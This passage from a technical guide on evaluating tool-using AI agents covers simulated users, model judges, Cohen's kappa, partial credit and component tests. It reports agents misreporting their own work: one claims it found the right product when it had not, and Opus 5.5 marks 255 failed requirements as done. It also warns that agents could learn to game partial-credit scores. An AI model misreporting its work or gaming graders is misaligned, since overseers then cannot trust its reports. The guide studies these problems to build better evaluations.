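| τ-Knowledge | 194 | not given | 2% |

The first three rows come from *τ²-Bench*, where two annotators reviewed each conversation, and the last from *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a later addition to the series. The telecom user makes fewer errors, probably because it can check a simulated phone when the agent asks about the signal instead of making something up.

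These rates depend on the model that plays the user and on the language. In *J-tau*, the Japanese version, GLM-5.2 passed 279 of 342 retail runs. A model judge attributed 36 of the 63 failures to the simulated user, 23 to the agent and 4 to the benchmark.

*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) attributes 21% of the failures in conversations with real people to the user, so an evaluator who wants to know how a service will perform should keep ordinary human confusion in the test. The evaluator should remove only errors that contradict the simulated user's instructions, because the grader's expected outcome depends on the user following them.

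### Deciding whose fault a failure was

To assign fault, the evaluator needs the simulated user's private instructions as well as the conversation. The main question is whether a correct agent could still have succeeded after the user's mistake. In the two-order example, the answers might be:

| What happened | Cause of the failure |
|---|---|
| The customer asks to cancel order C instead of A, and confirms it when asked | Simulated user |
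| The customer gives the wrong zip code, then corrects it; the agent later changes the default address | Agent, since the customer's mistake did no lasting harm |
| The customer claims that a manager has waived the identity check, and the agent believes it | Agent, since the policy allows no such exception |
| The reference address includes an apartment number that isn't in the customer's instructions | Benchmark |

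Passing runs need the same review, because a simulated user can also help the agent by mistake, for instance by volunteering a detail the agent was supposed to look up. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the series in Southeast Asian languages, therefore labels critical user errors as helping or hindering the agent.

Removing only the failures caused by the user or the benchmark inflates the score. In the J-tau retail example, removing those 40 failures would raise GLM-5.2's success rate from 81.6% to 92.4%, but some of the 279 passes may also have depended on a user error. It is fairer to discard every run with a critical user error, whether it passed or failed, and rerun the task.

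The software can also attribute a failure to the wrong cause. The original tau-bench code treats an empty response or a badly formed tool call as an infrastructure error, retries up to three times, and then leaves the run out of the score. But some models often cause these errors themselves. *J-tau* counts them as failures if they come from the agent and discards the run only if they come from the simulated user. With that change alone, Qwen3.5-4B's score on the original English airline tasks fell from 93.3% to 28.7%. Most stronger models' scores changed much less.

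Removing the simulated user can help show whether an agent struggles with the task or with the conversation. *τ²-Bench* did this in telecom by giving the agent a written description of the problem and control of the customer's phone. When the agents had to guide a simulated customer instead, success fell by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 for o4-mini.

### Setting up a model judge

A model judge needs evidence, written criteria and a fixed form for its verdict. For the parts of the two-order example that a program can't easily decide, the instructions might be:

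```
You will see the messages, tool calls and tool results, in order.
Treat the agent's statements as claims, not as proof.

1. Did the agent list both changes before making either one?
2. Did the customer then clearly agree to both?
3. Did the agent say that the refund takes five to seven business days?

Answer each question "yes", "no" or "cannot tell",
and quote the message that decides it.
```

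The second line matters because judges tend to accept the agent's account of what it did. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a web task in which the agent had to open the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened one from the first row but wrote in its reasoning that it had found the right product. The judge, which couldn't see the page, accepted this. In another run, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

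Giving a judge more evidence doesn't always help. Lù and colleagues found that a GPT-4o mini judge was slightly less precise with both a screenshot of the final page and a text description of its structure than with the screenshot alone. For phone tasks, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that 48 screenshots spread over the run worked better than only the last one, but that 192 very small ones worked worse than 48 larger ones. The judge should see whatever a person would need to answer the question, at a readable size. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges that can use tools to inspect the environment, which would let them check a shopping cart, for example.

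Asking the judge separate questions is better than asking it to rate the whole conversation, because the answers show which requirement the agent missed and people can check each one. The "cannot tell" option keeps the judge from guessing, and the quotation lets a reviewer check a verdict in seconds. A program can also confirm that the quoted message exists.

It's sensible to use a judge from a different developer than the agent, since Wu and colleagues cite evidence that models favor output from their own family. Adding more judges is less clearly useful. In UserSWE, a second model reviews each decision by the first, and it rewrote 40.9% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 62.4% of the decisions it reviewed and Claude Opus 5 rewrote 25.4%, and the rewrites included changes to the simulated user's next message. The two models often disagreed, but without human verdicts for comparison, we can't tell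 whether the review made the verdicts more accurate. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges on tool calling, a jury of six models did no better than the best single judge.

### Judging factual claims in MCP-Atlas

Each task in MCP-Atlas has a list of factual claims that a correct answer must contain, and a judge decides whether the answer includes each one. If a customer asks when order B will arrive and what it cost, the claims might be "Order B arrives on May 14" and "Order B cost $86". An answer with only the date would satisfy one of the two claims. MCP-Atlas uses separate claims instead of a single overall judgment partly because overall judgments can depend on style, so a wordy answer and a short one can get different scores even when both are correct.

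Zhang and colleagues tested the judge on 500 tasks, using answers whose correct verdicts they knew:

| Test | What should happen | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Give the judge the reference claims word for word | It accepts every claim | It did so on 475 tasks and missed at least one claim on 25 |
| Submit the same input twice | The verdict stays the same | It changed on 72 tasks |
| Give it a correct paraphrase | It passes | It failed on 47 tasks |
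| Change values by 4% | The answer passes, since the stated tolerance is 5% | It failed on 100 tasks |
| Change values by 6% | The answer fails | It passed on 40 tasks |

The 72 changed verdicts came at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. A single verdict on a task therefore depends partly on chance. Agents' real answers are less tidy than these test answers, so they may produce different error rates.

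The tolerance errors are the easiest to fix. The judge can extract the number from the answer, and a program can then apply the rule:

```python
within_tolerance = abs(value - target) <= 0.05 * abs(target)
```

The program always gives the same result for the same two numbers.

Even a perfectly accurate judge of claims would pass an answer that contains every required claim along with a false one. If that matters, the evaluator needs to add a question about unsupported statements.

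### LiveMCPBench: 23 runs of the same set-up

Vaghasiya and colleagues, who also audited the 496 verdicts, ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and the same 95 tasks. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks. The mean was 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

Not all of this variation comes from the judge, because each rerun included new attempts by the agent, which may have solved a task in one run and failed it in the next. The scorer then called a model twice for each task, first to write a new list of key points from the task description and then to judge the run against that list. Two identical attempts could therefore be judged on different criteria, and the judge could reach different verdicts even on the same criteria. People had written steps for each task, but the scorer used them only if the first call failed.

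The spread is large even for a random process. If every task had the same 69.4% chance of passing, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be

√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) = 0.047, or 4.7 points.

Tasks that always pass or always fail would make it smaller. The observed 5.4 points therefore suggest that few tasks had a stable verdict, or that something such as a tool outage affected many tasks at once in some runs. With only 23 runs, the difference between 4.7 and 5.4 could also be chance.

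An evaluator can separate the causes by using saved runs:

1. Judge the same runs several times with the same criteria. Any variation comes from the judge.
2. Judge them again with newly written criteria each time. Any additional variation comes from the criteria.
3. Run the agent again and judge the new runs with the original criteria. Any further variation comes from the agent and its environment.

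Writing the criteria once, checking them and keeping them fixed removes the second source completely.

### Cohen's kappa

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong, so an evaluator also needs to compare its verdicts with people's. The simplest measure is the share of runs on which they agree, but this can be misleading when most runs pass. Suppose experts pass 90 of 100 runs, and the judge also passes 90, though not the same ones:

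| | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 82 | 8 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 2 |

The judge and the experts agreed on 84 of the 100 runs, but the judge caught only two of the ten bad ones. A judge that passed every run would have agreed with the experts on 90.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

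Here both pass 90% of the runs. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both pass a run 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so *p*ₑ = 0.82. This gives

κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that passes everything scores 0. If the experts and the judge had each passed half of the runs and still agreed on 84%, kappa would be 0.68. By a common convention, values from 0.4 to 0.6 are moderate and values above 0.6 are substantial.

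In *AgentLTL* (2026), a rule-based measure and a model judge each assessed whether the tool results supported the answer in 1,917 runs. They agreed on 77.6% of the runs, but kappa was only 0.09. Both rejected most answers, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance.

Kappa can also understate a judge's accuracy. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which looks for coding agents that overstep their limits, points out that when violations are very rare, a few disagreements can push kappa close to zero even though the judge is right about almost every run. It's best to publish the two-by-two table, which also shows whether the judge's errors are mostly false passes or false fails.

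### Validating a judge against people

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, validates its judge in a way worth copying. Three experts independently labeled 100 runs, 20 from each of five agent configurations, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They gave separate verdicts on the agent and the simulated user. They saw the same information as the judge, so any disagreement came from interpreting it differently.

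If the experts see only the evidence the judge saw, they will also miss anything important it leaves out, so it's worth having someone inspect the full record and the environment for a few of the runs. A sample of 100 is enough to reveal a bad judge but not to compare two good ones, since 90% agreement has a margin of error of about 6 points.

The sample should contain plenty of both passes and failures. The evaluator should set aside some labeled runs while revising the judge's instructions, then measure the judge's agreement with the labels on those runs. A judge that works for one agent may not work for a newer one that writes more persuasive reports, so the evaluator should recheck the judge when the agents change.

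Experts also disagree with each other. Two annotators agreed on 89.3% of the web runs that Lù and colleagues had labeled twice, and pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time on average in Wang and colleagues' phone tasks. In both projects, the annotators discussed their disagreements before settling on a label.

Judges vary widely in how well they match people. Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on 1,302 web runs, and none had a precision above 70%, so experts considered at least 30% of the runs each judge passed to be failures. The benchmarks' own rule-based graders had a higher precision, 83.8%, but they passed only 55.9% of the successful runs. One rejected the answer "The closest national park to Portland [...] is Acadia National Park" because it required the park's name alone.

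Wang and colleagues' results, from August 2026, look much better. On 931 phone runs, the best judge agreed with the final human labels 90.9% of the time. It was a simple design with sampled screenshots and balanced instructions, and it did at least as well as more elaborate ones. But accuracy and precision aren't directly comparable. Suppose a judge is right about 90% of successful runs and 90% of failed ones. If half the runs succeed, its precision is 90%. If only 20% succeed, its precision is

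0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 69%.

About half of the phone runs succeeded, while agents failed most of the web tasks, so part of the difference may come from the runs rather than the judges. Judges also err in different directions, which could matter more than a small difference in accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that one model mostly rejected successful runs and another mostly accepted failures.

Narrow questions tend to produce better agreement. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave its judge grading notes and had it decide each subgoal separately. Kappa with a human rater was between 0.84 and 0.92, although ambiguous cases counted as agreement. In *ToolTurns* (2026), kappa was 0.68 for whether the agent completed the task but 0.53 for five aspects of conversation quality. The quality scores were also poor evidence of task completion, because the two measures ranked the agents quite differently,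 with a correlation of 0.23.

Agreement between two model judges is no substitute for comparing their verdicts with people's. In *AgentJudgeBench*, judges agreed with each other more often when they didn't have the correct answer (92.6%) than when they did (79.1%). The paper attributes the higher agreement to a prompt that pushed all the judges toward the same verdicts, rather than to real consensus.

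### Letting programs decide the facts first

A judge can do less damage if it never decides anything that a program can check. Vaghasiya and colleagues built Tool-Veritas, which is unrelated to Veritas, on this principle. After each turn, programs check required facts about the environment, such as whether a file or a calendar event exists. If any check fails, the run fails. A model judge assesses matters such as policy and the quality of the agent's messages only if every check passes.

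For the two-order example, programs would decide conditions 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the judge would decide the rest:

```python
def grade(run):
    if not all(check(run) for check in fact_checks):      # conditions 1, 2, 3, 6
        return "fail"
    answers = [judge(q, run) for q in judge_questions]    # conditions 4, 5, 7
    if "no" in answers:
        return "fail"
    if "cannot tell" in answers:
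        return "ask a person"
    return "pass"
```

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran six models on 70 tasks, and Tool-Veritas agreed with experts on 401 of the 420 runs (95.5%). The published totals imply a kappa of 0.83. All 19 disagreements were false fails. The agreement rate is higher than the 69% to 90% in their audit of other benchmarks, but the tasks and most of the models were different, so easier tasks with clearer outcomes could explain the improvement, rather than Tool-Veritas's design. The experiment also barely tested the judge. Of the 348 runs that passed every program check, 346 passed overall, so the judge changed at most two verdicts.

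A weakness of this design is that the judge can't correct a wrong program check. In the tau2-bench task where the grader looked for "1628" instead of the correct total of $708, the run would still fail.

UserSWE offers a way around this for code. If a test seems to reject a valid solution, the judge can propose a different test, but it can't declare the solution correct. The new test must pass on the agent's code and fail on the original code, and existing features must still work. A second model then decides whether the new test still checks the behavior that the task requires. In one case, the original test called a battery function by a name that the agent hadn't used. The new test used the agent's function and checked the same 22 voltages, and the agent's code passed. About half of the proposals succeeded. Of the 62 that didn't, the second model had to reject only nine. Running the tests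 ruled out the rest, 47 because the agent's code didn't pass the new test or had broken something else, and 6 because the new test also passed on the original code.

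## Giving partial credit for incomplete runs

If a customer asks to cancel two orders, a pass-or-fail grader gives zero both to an agent that cancels only one and to an agent that never replies. Partial credit distinguishes these runs by scoring each between 0 and 1 according to how much of the task the agent completed.

Partial credit matters most when a benchmark is hard for the agents. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents work through coding tasks in steps and build on their own earlier code. None of the nine models ever succeeded on 38 of the 69 tasks, so more than half of the benchmark has no effect on a ranking by completed tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, solved the whole task in 18.5% of its runs but passed 56.8% of the steps.

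Step scores also help locate failures. For every model, success fell most sharply between the first and second fifths of a task, so agents tended to go wrong early. This average doesn't show which step went wrong first in a particular run, or whether the agent could have recovered.

Partial credit is useful in training too. Reinforcement learning improves a model by favoring its better attempts, which is impossible when every attempt at a task scores zero. But the model may learn to earn partial credit without finishing the task.

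### Two agents and ten tasks

Suppose each of ten tasks requires five changes to a database. Agent X makes four of the five changes on every task. Agent Y completes six tasks and makes none of the required changes on the other four.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Tasks completed | 0% | 60% |
| Half weight to each | 0.40 | 0.60 |

X has the higher average progress, but Y completes more tasks. Which agent is more useful depends on what happens to the unfinished work. If someone finishes it by hand, they have ten changes to make for X and twenty for Y. But X's are spread over ten tasks and Y's over four, and the person has to work out what is missing from each task. If that takes time *a* per task and each missing change takes time *b*, the total is 10*a* + 10*b* for X and 4*a* + 20*b* for Y, so X saves more work only if *a* is less than about 1.7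 times *b*. If nobody checks the work, X is useless, and a half-finished task can be worse than one never started, for instance when money has left one account but not reached the other.

### Share of tests passed

For code, the simplest measure is

progress = tests passed / tests counted.

A partial score based on tests depends heavily on which tests are counted. *WideSWE* (2026), a benchmark of changes that span several repositories, reports fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests separately. One Gemini configuration passed 97.2% of the pass-to-pass tests but only 8.7% of the fail-to-pass tests. A subset of 89 tasks has 2,532 fail-to-pass tests and 18,051 pass-to-pass tests. Untouched code passes all the pass-to-pass tests, so if an evaluator pooled the two kinds, an agent that did nothing would score 18,051 / 20,583 = 88%.

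It's usually better to calculate the share of tests passed for each task and then average the shares, since a task with 200 tests isn't necessarily more important than one with 10. WideSWE instead divides the total number of passed tests by the total number of tests, which gives more weight to repositories with many tests. A Claude Opus configuration passed 74.3% of the fail-to-pass tests for bug fixes and 39.8% of those for new features. Its overall figure is 47.2% because the features have nearly four times as many tests. Weighting bug fixes and features equally would give 57.1%.

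Lei and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CoWork*, show how far this measure can be from completion. Each of their 101 assignments places an agent in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a brief handoff note, has to gather the requirements from colleagues and workplace records, and then changes a real repository. It completes an assignment only if all of the tests for it pass. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, lists the best results:

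| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

The other eight models completed at most one assignment each, so completion can hardly tell them apart.

An agent must meet every requirement to complete an assignment, which explains some of the gap between the two columns, but not all of it. If an assignment had six independent requirements and an agent met each one with probability 0.63, it would complete only 0.63⁶ = 6% of assignments. When Lei and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the full requirements at the start, the share of tests it passed rose to about 79%. By the same calculation, completion should have risen to 24%, but it didn't change. The extra information helped with parts of many assignments, but evidently not with whatever kept the agent from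 finishing them.

Cornelißen reports that, in the detailed analysis of Opus 5.5, 56% of the failed tests that could be traced to a requirement failed even though the agent knew the requirement. Opus 5.5 also reported 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests.

The same gap appears in Stripe's benchmark of payment integrations. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

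### Weighted checkpoints with a completion bonus

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of office work in a simulated software company, divides each task into checkpoints with different point values. It then adds a bonus for finishing:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × *C*

*C* is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. A completed task scores 1, and an unfinished one scores less than 0.5.

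This is the rule in the last row of the ten-task example. The ranking there depends on the choice to give completion half the weight. If completion has weight *w* and progress has weight 1 − *w*, X scores 0.8 × (1 − *w*) and Y scores 0.6 whatever *w* is, so Y leads only when *w* is above 0.25. A weight of one half still doesn't guarantee that the agent that completes more tasks ranks first. An agent that earns 95% of the points on every task but never completes one would average 0.475, while an agent that completes 45% of the tasks and earns nothing on the rest would average 0.45.

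The point values also need care. In the two-order example, three of the five reference calls only read data. If all five calls were equally weighted checkpoints, an agent could look up the customer and both orders, stop, and earn 60% of the points without doing anything the customer asked for. It would be better to give points for the cancellation and the new address, and only if the agent read the status first.

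### Milestones and forbidden events

A list of checkpoints doesn't show which ones must come before others. Lu and colleagues' ToolSandbox therefore arranges its checkpoints, called milestones, in a dependency graph. For the two-order task, a graph might look like this:

```
find_customer ──┬── read_order("A") ── cancel_order("A")
                └── read_order("B") ── update_address("B")
```

In each line, the milestone on the left must come first. The graph doesn't set an order between A and B, so the agent earns full credit for handling either one first.

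Milestones can be matched loosely, as with the text of a message. For milestone *i*, let sim*ᵢ*(*s*) be a similarity from 0 to 1 between what the milestone requires and what happened at moment *s* of the run. The grader tries to match each of the *n* milestones to a moment, *m*(*i*), in an order that the graph allows, and keeps the best match:

progress = max over *m* of (1/*n*) Σ sim*ᵢ*(*s*ₘ₍ᵢ₎)

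If the agent cancels order A before reading its status but does everything else correctly, the grader can't match both of those milestones in the right order. It gives credit for only one of them, so progress is 4/5 = 0.80.

Lu and colleagues also define forbidden events, which they call minefields. A single one cancels all the credit:

score = progress × *F*, where *F* = 0 if a forbidden event occurred and 1 otherwise.

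If changing the customer's default address were a forbidden event, an agent that completed all five milestones but also changed that address would score 0.

### Distance from a set of valid paths

*CORE* describes the acceptable sequences of tool calls as a deterministic finite automaton, a set of states connected by arrows that each stand for a tool call. A sequence is valid if it follows arrows from the start state to an accepted end state. The graph for the two-order task allows six sequences of the five reference calls, and an automaton can represent all six without listing them separately. It can also include loops, for example to let the agent read an order any number of times.

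CORE has five measures: Path Correctness, a combination of Path Correctness with Kendall's tau, Prefix Criticality, Harmful-Call Rate and Efficiency. Kendall's tau is a standard measure of whether two lists are in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five calls make ten pairs. If an agent cancels order A just before reading its status, but otherwise follows a valid path, nine pairs match the path's sequence and one is reversed, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

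A simple way to measure how close a run is to the valid paths is to count the edits that separate them. Let *d*(τ, *p*) be the smallest number of calls that someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn the agent's calls τ into the path *p*. Then

closeness = max over valid *p* of 1 − *d*(τ, *p*) / (length of the longer sequence).

An agent that makes all the right calls plus one unlisted but harmless lookup scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. An agent that never cancels order A, and so skips half the job, scores 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. Like call-level F1, this measure gives the two runs nearly the same score, so it is more useful for debugging than for ranking. CORE does measure harmful calls separately, so an average doesn't hide the worst actions.

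### Checklists tied to the task text

Checkpoints, milestones and automata take a lot of work because someone has to write them for each task. For tasks that already have a pass-or-fail grader, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) have a language model write a checklist instead, in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*. The model gets the task and the grader's code, but no runs or reference solution. Every checklist item must include an exact quotation from the task, and a program checks that the quotation appears there.

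A second model reads the log of a run and answers each item with yes, no or abstain. Tool results and file contents count as evidence, and the agent's own claims don't. The score is

yes answers / (yes answers + no answers).

A second version of the score counts the official verdict as one more item. If the run passed, a program also changes the answer to yes for every item the official tests cover. In one failed run, the log supported all nine items, but the official grader rejected the saved file. The run scores 9/9 = 1.0 from the log alone and 9/10 = 0.90 with the verdict included.

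Leaving abstentions out of the score avoids treating missing evidence as failure, but it can give a high score to a run whose log contains little evidence. A run with three yes answers, one no and four abstentions scores 0.75, even though the judge could assess only half of the checklist. Qin and colleagues therefore also report the share of items that the judge decided.

Qin and colleagues compared the checklist scores with human judgments of 96 runs. When people preferred one of two runs at the same task, the checklist score favored the same run 73.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for a single overall rating from the same judge model. However, when Qin and colleagues replaced the evidence for a yes answer with a plausible wrong value, the judge still answered yes in about 22% of cases.

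The log also limits what any checklist can measure. People who read only the logs gave officially passing runs an average of 8.86 out of 10 for progress, and failing runs 7.88. On SWE-bench Verified, the checklist gave identical scores to a solved and an unsolved run of the same task in 58 of 74 pairs. Checklists work better when meeting the requirements leaves visible evidence. In a Terminal-Bench task to publish a Python package, a failed run scored 0.67. The package had the right name, version and function, but the agent hadn't built the distributable file or started the server.

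Qin and colleagues used the method to study skills, which are written instructions an agent can consult for a particular kind of work. In 879 pairs of runs, the agent failed both with and without a skill. The score was more than 0.10 higher with the skill in 20.9% of those pairs, and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7%. A pass rate would not show any of these differences. But two runs of the same agent can differ by chance, so the skill probably didn't cause all of them.

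They advise against using the score as a training reward without further study. During training, an agent could learn to produce log entries that satisfy an item's wording without doing the work.

### The dispute over scoring the route

Partial credit can also lower the score of a run that passed. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGENTLENS* that a test result doesn't show whether an agent solved a problem methodically or stumbled on a fix. They care about the difference partly because developers often train new models on successful runs, and partly because trial and error is risky when an action can't be undone.

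AgentLens, which comes from Microsoft, first labels every action in a coding run as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). It then merges several other passing runs of the same task into a branching map of known solutions. Comparing the new run with this map gives four measures, each on a scale of 0 to 100:

quality = 0.20 × alignment + 0.15 × coverage + 0.30 × coherence + 0.35 × timing

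Alignment is high if the agent took the mapped actions in roughly the mapped order, while coverage doesn't depend on the order. Coherence is higher when the agent moves forward from exploration to implementation to verification. Timing compares how the agent divided its effort among the four kinds of action early, midway and late in the run.

Sahoo and colleagues chose these weights because they best separated passing runs from failing ones in 278 pilot runs. The weights are tuned to predict the outcome, which the tests already show, rather than to match anyone's opinion of good work. AgentLens uses a different score, with its own weights, to sort passing runs into Ideal, Solid and Lucky. Passing runs that score below 47 are Lucky, those that score 70 or higher are Ideal, and the rest are Solid.

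They scored 1,136 passing runs on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these, 20.2% were Ideal, 69.1% Solid and 10.7% Lucky. Ranking the eight models by the quality of their passing runs gave a different order from ranking them by pass rate:

| Model | Pass rate | Average quality of passing runs | Lucky share of passing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 66.2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 56.7 | 18.7% |
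| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 54.7 | 23.2% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 63.4 | 4.1% |

GPT-4o came last by pass rate but third by quality. Few users would choose it over Claude Opus 4.6 because of its quality ranking, since it failed almost two thirds of the time. Sahoo and colleagues say that the quality score should complement the pass rate, not replace it.

The main objection to scoring routes is that a task can have many good ones. Sahoo and colleagues classified 15 of the 122 Lucky runs as taking a valid approach that the map didn't contain. Without them, the Lucky share falls from 10.7% to 9.4%.

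Another 41 Lucky runs contained an incomplete fix that passed because the tests didn't cover the missing part. Those are false passes, and better tests would catch them without anyone having to judge how the agent worked. Sixteen Lucky runs came from a single task in the Requests library, and in two of them that the paper describes, the agent never edited the library's source code. Unchanged code should fail a fail-to-pass test, so either the logs are missing some edits or something is wrong with the tests. An evaluator who finds such runs should check the harness before criticizing the agent's process.

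The other objection is that users need the result. If a patch is correct, a developer who merges it has little reason to care whether the agent read the files in an unusual order. The developer may care about the cost, but an evaluator can show that by reporting the token count, without a quality score. For example, GPT-4.1 used 2.6 million tokens on a one-line fix in Django and kept exploring for 57 steps after the tests had passed.

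Some tasks restrict how the agent may reach a result. *GroundEval* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers a question about March 5 with a document from March 12. The answer may be true, but the agent used information it shouldn't have had. GroundEval therefore scores the answer and the validity of the route separately. The shop's rule that the customer must say yes before a cancellation also restricts the route.

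### An agent that repairs its own mistake

Suppose an agent edits some code, runs a test and sees it fail. It then investigates, corrects the edit and runs the test again, which passes. AgentLens calculates coherence (here from 0 to 1) as

forward moves / (forward moves + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries / all moves).

A move is a change from one action to the next, and a blind retry repeats much the same action without learning anything new. The formula gives these results for three runs that all end with the same correct patch:

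| Run | Forward moves | Backward moves | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explores, edits, tests | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Explores, edits, tests, explores again, repairs the edit, tests again | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Explores, edits, never tests | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The agent that found and fixed its own mistake gets a lower score than the one that never checked its work. Other parts of AgentLens penalize the missing test, so the overall ranking may well be different. The software may also deviate from the published formula. One of the paper's case studies has five exploration steps and one implementation step, for which the formula should give 1.00, but Sahoo and colleagues report 0.40.

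The data in AgentLens suggest that going back is not a sign of poor work. Regression loops appeared in 47.6% of the Ideal runs and only 18.0% of the Lucky ones, probably because the Ideal runs were longer and more thorough.

A grader that checks only the outcome passes all three runs. That seems right for code in a private workspace, where the mistake only used extra time and tokens. Passing the run is harder to justify in the shop, where the customer may get a cancellation email before the agent restores an order. The grade should depend on whether the mistake affected anyone before the agent repaired it. An evaluator can therefore ignore harmless detours, fail any run in which the agent takes a harmful action or skips a step the policy requires, and report time and token use separately. Route scores remain useful for debugging. They may also help developers choose runs for training, but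 Sahoo and colleagues have not yet tested whether a model trained on high-scoring runs performs better.

### Rules for giving partial credit

**The progress score should exclude steps that any agent would complete.** The evaluator should run an agent that does nothing and one that only looks things up, then remove every item that either one passes from the score. Those items should still be conditions for completing the task. Pass-to-pass tests, for example, earn no credit, but a run that breaks one should not count as complete.

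**A harmful action should cancel all partial credit.** An agent that makes four of five required changes but also refunds a stranger should score 0, even if it later gets the money back. In *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), agents work through simulated nine-hour days at a company, and a day counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and takes no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days, and 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. A score of 0 doesn't show whether an agent caused harm or just failed to do the work, so the evaluator should also publish the number of harmful actions.

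**Always report full completion beside partial credit.** A single blended number can hide an agent like X, which never finishes anything. A grader that follows all three rules might look like this:

```python
def score(run):
    done = [check(run) for check in checkpoints]       # an idle agent fails these
    intact = all(check(run) for check in conditions)   # an idle agent passes these
    harmful = [name for name, occurred in forbidden.items() if occurred(run)]
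    return {
        "complete": all(done) and intact and not harmful,
        "progress": 0 if harmful else sum(done) / len(done),
        "harmful": harmful,
    }
```

The evaluator would then report "0% complete, 0.80 progress" for X and "60% complete, 0.60 progress" for Y on the ten tasks, along with any harmful actions. Readers who plan to finish the work by hand can weigh the two numbers differently from those who plan to leave the agent unsupervised.

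## Testing components separately or whole scenarios

A partial-credit score shows how far an agent got, but often not why it stopped. An agent that never changes order B's address may have chosen the wrong tool, misread the order's status or forgotten half of the request. Component tests can separate such causes, usually by putting the model in a fixed situation and scoring its next action. The two-order task could supply a test for each of five abilities:

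| Ability | Component test |
|---|---|
| Choosing a function | The customer wants to cancel order A, and the tools include both `cancel_order` and `return_order` |
| Filling in arguments | The customer gives the new address over two messages, and the model has to combine them |
| Abstaining | The customer asks for gift wrapping, which none of the tools can arrange |
| Reading a result | `read_order("A")` returns "shipped", so the model must not cancel |
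| Planning | The model lists its intended steps, and the status checks and the customer's yes must come before the changes |

Component tests and scenario benchmarks compare as follows:

| | Component tests | Scenario benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| What a failure tells you | Which ability failed, in one known situation | That the job went wrong; someone has to read the run to find out why |
| Cost | Often a single model call | Many model calls, a working environment and often a simulated user |
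| Reproducibility | High, with fixed inputs and usually a program as grader | Lower, because each run can take a different course |
| Realism | Low, since the history is short or already correct | Higher, though the users and tools are usually simulated |
| Predicting performance in use | Can reveal that a model lacks a necessary ability | Better in principle, if the scenarios resemble the real work |

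Whole scenarios cost much more to run than component tests. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $0.008 per item on BFCL and $1.19 per task on SWE-bench Verified. At those rates, all 5,343 BFCL items in the paper's pool would cost about $43, and the 500 SWE-bench tasks about $595.

Kutschka and Geiger rate BFCL the most reproducible of the four benchmarks they compare. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025) warns that tau-bench's simulated user adds significant variance.

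### How small errors add up

An agent can do well on every component test and still fail many tasks. If a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, then

success = *p*ⁿ.

With 95% accuracy per step, an agent completes 0.95¹⁰ = 60% of ten-step tasks. If it also repairs a share *r* of its errors, then

success = (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))ⁿ.

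If an agent repairs half of its errors, its chance of completing all ten actions correctly rises to 0.975¹⁰ = 78%, the same gain as halving the error rate. But a test that stops after one action can't measure repair. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) therefore lists a separate recovery rate, which measures how often an agent finishes a task after a tool has failed.

### Why real steps are not independent

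An early error changes what the model sees later. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, tested chains of calls that each depend on the previous result. In chains of six, Llama-3.1-8B made 57% of its calls correctly when the harness supplied a correct history, but only 18% when it continued from its own earlier calls.

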